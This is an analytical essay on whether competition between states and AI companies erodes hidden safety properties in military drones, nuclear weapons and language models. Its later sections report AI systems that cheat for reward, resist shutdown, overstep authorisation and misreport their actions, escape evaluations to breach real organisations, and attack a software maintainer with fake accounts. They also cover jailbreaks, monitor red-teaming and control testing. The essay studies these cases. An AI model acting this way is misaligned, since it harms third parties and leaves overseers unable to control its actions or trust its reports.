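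A simpler drone may take less time to copy. Iran captured a ScanEagle, a small American surveillance drone, in December 2012 and unveiled its own version about ten months later. Even a drone designed to be used once can be worth studying. By December 2025, the US had reverse-engineered the Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone, and deployed a squadron of its own version, called LUCAS, in the Middle East.

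### Cheap drones that carry trained models

An air force can try to keep a few expensive drones away from places where an enemy might recover them, but an army that launches cheap attack drones by the thousand has to expect the enemy to collect some. Most will explode or break up, but others will lose power, get caught in a net or fail to detonate. The Department of War plans to buy 60,000 drones after its second Gauntlet. If one in a thousand of those came down intact behind enemy lines, the enemy would have 60 to examine.

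Protection also costs more relative to the price of each drone. The contractor on one programme GAO reviewed in 2004 estimated that protection might add $3,372 to each future unit. The department hopes to pay about $3,000 for a whole attack drone. At that price, $180 million would buy 60,000 unprotected drones, but only about 28,000 with $3,372 of protection on each. The estimate is more than twenty years old and comes from a different kind of system, and a small drone might use much cheaper protection, such as a commercial chip with built-in encryption. Still, a manager with a price target would find even a few hundred dollars hard to justify.

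Huber and Scott accept that protection is sometimes not worth the money. For example, they think the manager of a $50 million development programme might reasonably refuse to spend $10 million to gain five years of protection. They also see little point in guarding a special-purpose chip if commercial chips will match it within three to five years.

On this reasoning, an expendable drone should carry nothing worth protecting. The army can build it from ordinary commercial parts, load it with keys that expire after one flight and keep its camera from storing images. This is cheaper than protecting secrets on board, and it still works if the enemy is more skilled than expected. The buyer can also check the design fairly easily by asking for a list of everything on board. This seems the better approach for a drone that a person steers all the way to its target.

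It is harder to apply to a drone that has to find its own target after losing its radio link, because that drone needs a trained model on board. Even if the model contains no secret technology, it might be valuable to an enemy. He could show a captured copy thousands of pictures of his own vehicles under different paint or netting, and note which ones it missed. He would lose nothing when a disguise failed in these tests, and what he learned would probably work on every drone running the same model. Encryption might stop him from copying the model, but he could still learn something by watching how a working drone reacted.

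Such a model would be critical under the handbook's definition, because compromising it would make the whole fleet less effective in combat. A manager could easily miss this. GAO met one who thought his weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technologies was classified.

An army could also replace the model before the enemy has time to use what he learns. Suppose a model stays in service for *U* days, the enemy captures a drone after *a* days and he needs another *T* days to find a weakness. He can then exploit it for

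*U* − *a* − *T* days

If *U* is 180, *a* is 10 and *T* is 20, he has 150 days. Protection that raises *T* to 110 leaves him 60 days. Replacing the model every 30 days leaves him none, even without protection, provided that the new model does not share the old one's weakness. The two models may well share it if the builder trains both on similar images.

Replacing models every 30 days would protect the army against capture, but each new model needs fresh tests, so the army would have less time to check goal stability.

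### Whether a race explains the neglect

The early neglect of anti-tamper work is poor evidence of race pressure. It was already common in 1999, when the US had no close military rival. GAO blamed cost, schedules, subjective definitions, immature techniques and too little help for managers, and did not mention competition with another country. Foreign progress was one of the reasons for the anti-tamper policy, because the Defense Department had reported that more countries could reverse-engineer its weapons. Losing a drone does more harm to its owner when a rival has the skill to exploit it, so a skilled rival gives the owner more reason to protect it.

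The reviews do support other parts of the argument. Protection took money and time from goals that managers had to meet, and an unprotected weapon could pass its tests. Managers who had left protection out sometimes added it when someone with authority asked. One of the two managers who had claimed to have no critical technologies later protected his system as a condition of exporting it. By 2005, DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, a rule from the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, required officials to consult the anti-tamper office before proposing to transfer equipment containing critical information. Weapons kept for American use faced a weaker check, although the enemy could capture them in battle.

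If managers treat protection as an extra, they will tend to cut it when a rival's progress, or anything else, shortens the schedule or lowers the target price. The drone programme of 2026 faces pressure on both schedule and price, and the reported scoring of its first two competitions did not cover capture. Race pressure is therefore a plausible reason for neglect now, but cost alone could produce the same result in a drone meant to sell for $3,000. Separating the two would require comparing what similar programmes spent on protection with and without a rival close behind. Outsiders cannot easily do this, because programmes record their anti-tamper decisions in classified annexes.

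## What race pressure does to alignment work at AI companies

An army can ask for anti-tamper protection while engineers are still designing a drone. It has much less say over a large language model, because a company has usually trained the model for other customers before the army sees it. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. If a company skimps on goal stability to release a model before its competitor, the army buys a model with less stable goals and may use it in intelligence, planning and cyber units at once.

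For these models, the race between companies therefore matters at least as much as the race between states. CNAS argues that a contest over visible measures of superiority discourages alignment work. It also expects competition to cause "structural underinvestment" in alignment research, and wants federal agencies to fund some of that research. Companies have a commercial reason to do alignment work, since customers will give less access and authority to a model they don't trust. But alignment science offers few reliable ways to tell whether a company is doing enough, so even a company that wants to do enough might not know how much to spend.

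CNAS gives no figures for what companies spend, so its claim rests on their incentives. Those incentives have grown stronger since it published the paper in March 2026. According to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models. The company went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

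### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. People familiar with the process blamed competition. One former tester said it took two months of testing to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

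OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, because an automated test can put more questions to a model in a day than a person can in a month. Automated tests are less useful for dangers that a tester finds only by working with a model for a long time and trying things nobody had listed. The anonymous accounts support the modest claim that hidden properties get less attention in a race, but they don't show what a longer test of o3 would have found.

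Some companies also released models before publishing the usual safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its first safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its document in August. A late document does not mean the company skipped the tests, but customers had to choose without that evidence, while the models' benchmark scores were available from the first day.

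CNAS says Grok 4 was arguably the best model available at its launch but had a pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved significantly on earlier models but had a marked tendency to cheat on tasks to earn reward. Later OpenAI and Anthropic models were more capable and also misbehaved less, which weakens the claim that safety consistently lags capability. CNAS concludes that safety work sometimes keeps pace with capability and sometimes lags.

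The companies' written policies show the influence of rivals more directly. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had made a stronger commitment than most, pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

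This change is the clearest evidence of race pressure at any of these companies, because the policy makes the decision to pause depend on a rival's position. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good if others carried on. That may well be true, but it is also what a company in a race would be expected to conclude. The change weakened a promise about future conduct but did not in itself reduce any safety work. The new policy also introduced public safety roadmaps and risk reports, which could make some of that work easier for outsiders to judge.

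### What safety training costs

A company has less reason to cut safety training if the training doesn't make its models less capable. Researchers call any such loss of capability an *alignment tax*, and they have measured it several times, with very different results.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers. Its scores fell on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but mixing in some of the original training text greatly reduced the losses. People also preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training therefore improved the quality that customers would notice more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

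In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the alignment tax depended on model size. After similar training, small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without examples, and equally well on tests with them.

The tax was much higher in *Safety Tax* (2025), in which Huang and colleagues trained a model that already reasoned well to refuse harmful requests. The training reduced the share of harmful requests it complied with from about 60 percent to below 1 percent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on reasoning problems by about 31 percentage points. Gentler training lowered accuracy by only about 7 points but left the model complying with about 31 percent of harmful requests. A company with more time and data could probably do better, but a race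 leaves it less time.

Some protections require extra computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The filters reduced the success rate of automated attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent. The model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests, but running it took 23.7 percent more computing. On an annual computing bill of $100 million, that would add nearly $24 million for something most customers never see. About a year later, Anthropic reported a version that needed only about 1 percent more computing.

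In the drone example, *g* measures how far hidden work competes with visible work. It seems to be negative for some safety training and strongly positive for other kinds, and research can lower it. According to CNAS, models that learn to cheat during training can become more likely to deceive and sabotage elsewhere. This spread much less when developers told the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable, which takes almost no extra effort.

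In another Anthropic experiment that CNAS cites, standard safety training produced models that behaved well on prompts similar to the training prompts but remained misaligned on other tasks. A hurried company could therefore get a good safety score with little effort or expense while leaving the hidden misalignment largely unchanged. A careless government buyer could encourage this. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and CNAS warns that if the government penalises companies whenever that reasoning shows bad intent, the companies may train models to stop showing it.

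### Pauses and a shelved model

AI companies do not always sacrifice safety properties that customers cannot see. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking back, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

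Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This looks like a case where *g* is positive, because training that rewards persistence can also teach a model to persist when it should stop and ask.

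Up to the release decision, this case is close to what the strong claim predicts, because visible reliability rose and controllability fell in the same system. A customer would notice an unfinished task at once but might not notice an unauthorised step, especially if the model's report omitted it. The prediction failed when OpenAI examined controllability and abandoned the launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some training after their models broke out of tests. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for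 several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal research model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got past limits on its internet access during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more precautions.

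After the breaches, controllability was probably protected because it had become visible. Outside organisations had suffered intrusions, and officials and journalists were asking about them. The September incident was less public at first, but OpenAI could see it because it had paid for monitoring. An army might find that incident less reassuring, since two and a half hours is a long time to take to stop a system that has exceeded its limits.

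GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain this way, because only OpenAI had the test results. The company may have thought the model unsafe, but it also had reason to expect that users would find out. If a model seriously oversteps its instructions once in 100,000 tasks and customers give it a million tasks a day, this will happen about ten times a day, and somebody will complain within a week. A military planning staff that gives it 50 tasks a day would wait about five and a half years, on average, for the first case. Mass use can protect a commercial model against faults that appear in ordinary work, and armed forces benefit if they buy the same model, but it gives little protection against a fault that only war would trigger.

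We know about this decision because OpenAI announced it. A company that saw similar results and released its model anyway would have had little reason to tell a newspaper. One shelved launch shows that a company in a race can act on a hidden property, but it doesn't show how often companies do so. The decision also depended on tests that models can sometimes recognise as tests.

### The dispute over limits on Claude

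Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War concerns a different kind of safety measure, a contractual limit that everyone could read. In autumn 2025 the department wanted Anthropic's model Claude on an internal platform called GenAI.mil and asked the company to permit "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

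Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept the term, according to a court opinion recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

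Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports Anthropic's view that domestic surveillance would violate individual rights and that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On this view, Anthropic's limits on both uses protect against misuse, and the limit on autonomous weapons also protects against failures of goal stability that no test has yet revealed. Sellers don't usually tell buyers that a product isn't good enough for a job, and in Akerlof's market for used cars, they don't disclose the faults they know about.

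The department maintains that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. This concern about controllability is serious because, if Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, a commander might meet a refusal during an operation, perhaps over a task that the contract allows but the model misreads, and he could not overrule the model as he could a hesitant officer.

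The definitions used so far assume that the people in charge agree, because resistance to misuse depends on what the owner has authorised and alignment depends on what developers and operators intend. They do not settle whether a system should refuse when its operator wants something its developer forbids, since the operator would see as a malfunction what the developer sees as a safeguard. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 bars suppliers from disabling or altering a fielded system without the government's approval, but Nguyen and Horowitz note that it does not specify who should decide which uses are lawful.

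Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's measures "illegal and baseless", but accepted that the department was free to choose its supplier. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, MeriTalk reported. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she also found that the department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, and that the real motive was to punish the company for publicly criticising the government.

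A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, under a broader law that allows a supplier to be a risk without being an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces disclosed limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation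 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits Anthropic describes (Freedom Bunker (2026), in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

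The dispute is only indirect evidence for the argument about hidden properties, because the department could see the limits and rejected them, so nothing eroded unnoticed. But it may have taught other suppliers that they risk exclusion if they write their doubts into a contract and can keep the business by staying quiet about them. In the drone example, that would lower *d*, the builder's return on hidden work, at least for the work of telling the buyer about weaknesses. The loss of a contract need not be decisive. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.01% of the company's value when it went public, although Anthropic had warned that the designation could cost it billions in other business.

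At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of any large language model the department might buy in Claude's place, whatever its maker has agreed to in the contract. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, partly so that one company's model can be used to check another's output. Excluding a leading developer leaves the department with fewer models it can use this way.

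## When competition and war protect hidden safety properties

Unlike an AI company, an army has to rely on its AI in war, and its soldiers may die if an enemy can hijack its drones. Its commanders also want forces that obey them. A capable enemy will search for any weakness it can exploit, so the more dangerous the rival, the more reason the army has to care about hidden safety properties. On this view, rivalry between states makes military AI safer.

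The political scientist Horowitz (2026) sets out much of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. He adds that modern militaries test their systems strictly and like full control over their weapons, especially weapons of mass destruction. The American military hesitates to adopt AI partly because it fears it cannot fully validate critical systems that contain AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more narrowly that militaries turn to AI to save money, time or staff, and that they do not feel those pressures in nuclear warfighting.

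In the drone example, a dangerous enemy would raise *d*, the return on hidden work. The value of *g* would often be negative, because a drone that resists jamming also hits more targets in battle.

Horowitz considers the reply that militaries everywhere run computer systems with well-known security holes. He answers that such a system works well unless somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm trained on too little data may fail even without enemy interference. This difference may explain why armies would take more care over goal stability, but Horowitz concedes the point on resistance to misuse, because a system that works well unless somebody hacks it has good visible reliability and a poor hidden property.

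He also limits his claim. Early in a technology's life, users tend to overestimate how well it works, and he sees the biggest risk where enthusiasm leads a military to field an algorithm that still has serious faults. A military at that stage may buy a faulty system even though it wants a reliable one. He expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take more risks with AI. A stronger rival could therefore make a state less careful.

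In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre replies that armed forces tolerate accidents. More than 5,000 US servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents accounted for nearly a third of all deaths in the services. He notes that the US submarine force is an exception, with very few accidents because of its strict procedures. Soviet and Russian submarines have had many more. The two navies were competing with each other, so competition alone cannot explain why one was so much safer. However, differences in money and engineering may matter as much as procedures.

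### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons should be the best case for the objection, because no owner wants one to go off by accident. They must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. According to War on the Rocks, a *permissive action link* is a code that somebody has to enter correctly before a warhead will arm. It helps prevent a detonation the president hasn't ordered, but it can also interfere with using the weapon when the order is given.

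Civilians pushed for these locks. Around 1960, members of Congress worried about the US nuclear weapons placed with NATO allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that no single device could make a weapon both safer and readier for use, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their purpose. The locks' backers renamed them from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links to make them sound less restrictive.

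President John F. Kennedy overruled the military when he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, the locks were meant to stop an "individual psychotic" and to prevent troops from using the weapons too early in a crisis or battle.

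Missiles based in the US took longer to get coded locks. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile, until a feasibility report was ready. Most American nuclear weapons had no coded locks throughout the 1960s, according to The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018).

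The locks on Minuteman missiles may not have prevented unauthorised launches even after they were installed. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, says that until 1977 crews had to set the unlocking panel to eight zeros before they turned their keys, and that they all knew the code. The Air Force denies that anyone ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair as saying that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, worried less about an unauthorised launch than about locks interfering with a wartime order. If he is right, an inspector who only counted locks would have found one in every launch centre without learning that the crews all knew the code.

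So commanders do value control, but control over a weapon includes both being able to fire it and being able to stop others from firing it. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command gave up some of its ability to stop others from firing its weapons to protect its own ability to fire them. Rivalry with the Soviet Union probably strengthened that preference, because a missile that its crew could not unlock in time would not deter anyone. But Kennedy ordered the European locks at the height of the same rivalry, which suggests that a race need not erode controllability if someone senior to the weapon's users insists on it.

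### The Drell panel and the Trident II missile

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to review the safety of American nuclear weapons. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that Cold War programmes had given explosive power, payload and range priority over safety. It also praised the safety record. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968.

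A nuclear warhead contains conventional explosive, which sets off the nuclear reaction. An accident that detonates this explosive can contaminate about 100 square kilometres with plutonium, even without a nuclear explosion. Designers can instead use an insensitive explosive, which detonates only in an impact at 1,200 miles an hour or more, whereas the ordinary kind can detonate at about 100. But the insensitive kind holds about two thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead needs more of it.

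In 1983, officials chose the ordinary explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's new Trident II missile, because they wanted the missile to reach its full range with eight warheads. They also thought the safety gain from a safer explosive was almost insignificant, because the Navy handled and deployed its missiles in isolated places. The panel described the tradeoffs each safer choice would have required.

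| Safer choice | Cost to the missile |
|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive, with smaller warheads | A modest loss of explosive power |
| Insensitive explosive, with the same warheads | About 10 percent of range |
| Insensitive explosive, with full power and range | One of the eight warheads |
| Third-stage propellant that does not detonate | Less than 4 percent of range |

The last row matters because the warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage motor. The panel feared that an accident while crews loaded a missile could detonate the motor and then the warheads beside it. The Navy could have removed that danger without losing range by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube, but its standard practice was to attach them first.

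Officials had weighed safety against range, but they may have misjudged the risk. In the three years before the panel reported, faster computers had let designers simulate explosions in three dimensions, and the results showed that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than anyone had thought, including the people who built them. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Defence Secretary Dick Cheney still maintained in May 1990 that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed".

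A much cheaper safety feature is harder for the objection to explain. In 1972 Sandia National Laboratory developed a system that isolates a warhead's firing circuits behind two switches, called strong links, so that stray electricity cannot arm it. Each switch has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is below

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

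which meets a standard that the Pentagon had set in 1968. The panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive. Yet by the start of 1990 only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had it, because the programme for improving old weapons had given priority to building new ones. One weapon without it was the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried while on alert. Experts had warned about it since 1974, but the Pentagon took it off alert only in June 1990, after the concern became public.

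For 16 years, the Pentagon kept a missile on alert that experts thought might scatter plutonium over an American air base. Safety reviews had little independence, because the service that used a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed it, and most members usually reported to that service. This supports the weak claim, although the panel had no period without a rival for comparison. After the Cold War, the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, partly because the US had retired older weapons. The argument would predict this, but retiring a weapon is different from taking more care over it.

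### A safety device that made a warhead unreliable

Sometimes safety comes first and reliability suffers. The W47, the warhead on the Navy's first Polaris submarine missiles, had a wire of neutron-absorbing metal in its core to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. A small motor had to pull the wire out before the warhead could work. In the mid-1960s, engineers discovered that in many warheads the wire had become brittle and was likely to break or jam, which would have made those warheads duds.

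The W47 counts against the strong claim, because its builders kept a hidden safety property and lost reliability. But that reliability was hidden too, since the Navy could not tell from daily use whether the warheads worked. The case also makes the Joint Chiefs' doubts about locks look more reasonable.

Good design can sometimes remove the conflict. The 1968 rules required that, if the explosive in a warhead detonated at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million. Designers had to achieve this through the nuclear design itself, without a device like the W47's wire.

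### Jammed shells in Ukraine

The US and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, so neither learned from combat how its warheads would perform. In Ukraine, Russian forces have attacked American guided weapons every day.

Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself with GPS. In a 2014 test in Arizona, DOT&E found it 97 percent reliable, against a requirement of 90 percent. By October 2010, US units in Afghanistan had fired 115 shells of earlier versions with 87 percent reliability, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur*. But the insurgents presumably had little ability to jam GPS, so even combat did not show how the shell would perform against an enemy who could.

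Ukrainian crews fired nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells between December 2022 and August 2023. Kyiv Post reported that the hit rate fell from 55 percent in January to 6 percent in August. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* gives 7 percent for July, so the rate was already low before August.

A confidential Ukrainian assessment blamed Russian jamming for Excalibur's decline, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. It also warned that the exact rate was unclear because crews had fired far fewer shells in the later months and nobody had observed where many of them landed. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that did not use GPS, also became less effective, for unknown reasons. Jamming was probably the main cause of Excalibur's decline, but the figures don't rule out other causes.

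The response varied by weapon. The US supplied Ukraine with JDAMs, which are GPS-guided bombs, in February 2023, and their hit rate fell within weeks. In May, the US and the manufacturers delivered a more jam-resistant version. Russia then increased its jamming, and the hit rate was lowest in July, though it stayed above 60 percent for much of the year. Ukrainian officials said they had also reported problems with Excalibur shells but received no response, and the US eventually stopped sending them. An American defence official said the Pentagon and manufacturers sometimes solved problems within hours or days, but gave no examples.

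Soldiers may also give up on a weapon before its maker can fix it. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of another weapon sent to troops at war that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". Ukraine had better results with the GBU-39, a small guided bomb dropped from aircraft, which hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time.

Combat therefore prompted a quick fix to JDAM and led Ukrainian crews to abandon Excalibur. In both cases, neglecting resistance to jamming hurt the builder, as the objection predicts. But the weakness was partly known beforehand, since the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some guided weapons. Jamming also differs somewhat from misuse, because a jammed shell misses its target but does not come under the enemy's control.

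### What war reveals

Ukraine discovered Excalibur's weakness quickly because Russian forces jammed the shells constantly, and observers could see many of the misses and connect them to the jamming. Suppose a weakness is exposed to the conditions that trigger it *n* times a month, causes a failure with probability *p* each time, and is correctly identified by the owner with probability *q* after each failure. The owner would then learn of it, on average, after

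1/(*n*·*p*·*q*) months

Ukrainian crews fired about 330 Excalibur shells a month. If jamming made half of them miss, and observers traced only one miss in ten to its cause, they would identify the problem in about two days. A fault that matters only in a severe crisis would take far longer to identify. If such a crisis happens once in ten years, the fault causes a failure in one crisis out of ten, and the owner identifies it half the time, the average wait would be 200 years.

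War soon reveals weaknesses that enemies attack often. Weaknesses that cause a single failure, cause failures only in a crisis, or cause failures the owner cannot trace come to light late or never. War usually raises *n*, but it can lower *q*, because wreckage often lies behind enemy lines and many things go wrong at once. An enemy can also keep *q* low by hiding the weaknesses it has found. An enemy jamming a shell gains nothing unless it interferes with the shell, but the militants who watched the Predator's video gained more by staying quiet.

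Most of an arms race happens before any war. Scharre points out that militaries in peacetime lack the direct feedback that companies get from a market. An army can therefore spend years hurrying to keep up with a rival without learning which hidden safety properties it has neglected.

Under this rule, war protects some kinds of resistance to misuse better than others. Enemies will try to jam a drone or take over its radio link from the first day of a war, and its operators will usually see it crash or turn round. How well a drone resists capture is less likely to show, because the owner of a captured drone may see only that other drones have started missing their targets, and blame the weather or better camouflage. An enemy who has planted a fault in an AI model may wait for a decisive battle to use it.

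War should expose some failures of goal stability, because it constantly changes the conditions in which a system works. If a drone strikes whatever is warmest, the enemy will soon light fires to distract it, and its owner will see drones wasted on them. But if the drone hits an ambulance far behind enemy lines, the owner may never find out, or may blame a bad sensor. The victims know what happened, but they cannot tell what goal the drone had learned, and the owner may not believe them.

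Whether competition and war protect controllability depends on how often control fails and who is harmed. If drones often ignore a command to return, their operators will notice within a week. The Patriot's errors in 2003 came to light quickly because the victims were allied aircrew. But an army that lets software speed up its decisions in a nuclear crisis may be unable to correct an error afterward.

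Horowitz notes that an AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated attacks because there is so little real data. In 1983, a Soviet warning system that did not use AI falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the alarm and reported a malfunction. His doubt exposed the fault in peacetime, and Horowitz worries that an officer with too much confidence in an AI system would be less likely to question a false alarm.

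## Technical evidence that makes hidden properties visible

An army has to look for faults in its drones if it does not want an enemy to reveal them first. Counting successful trials provides little information about rare failures, but the army can also attack its own drones, practise losing control of them, and examine how their builder trained them.

### Attacks by independent teams

In adversarial testing, an army pays skilled people to try to break a system. It might give a team ten intact strike drones and a month to read the drones' memory or take over their radio link. The team reports which attacks worked and how long each took. These results are the most direct evidence about resistance to misuse, but if the team fails, the army learns only that these people could not break the drones in a month.

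A buyer can learn more from how long an attack takes than from whether it eventually succeeds. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of request, in every leading model it tested. A simple pass/fail test would fail all of those models, even though some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat. Armies also buy anti-tamper protection to delay attackers.

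Testers can find more when they work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown weaknesses, including activity that the monitors did not cover. Someone who could only send the model questions would have had little chance of finding them. Such findings go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring.

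CNAS recommends that agencies test their controls as if the model were working against them. A team gets the access a misaligned model would have, such as the ability to send emails or read code, and tries to cause harm without triggering the controls. This tests controllability without requiring anyone to know the model's real goals. The method fails if the model can find an attack that the team cannot.

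### Test ranges that look real

Evaluators can run a system through a mock operation on a test range and record what it does, which gives evidence about its goal stability and controllability. CNAS wants ranges that closely replicate national security systems. It notes that researchers have done only limited work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave.

A range can fail because it is not sealed off from the real world. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack people outside the test. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as simulated.

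Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a simulation with no internet access. They restarted the model just before the attack from a summary of its earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. But even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An army therefore cannot learn how a model will behave just by asking it.

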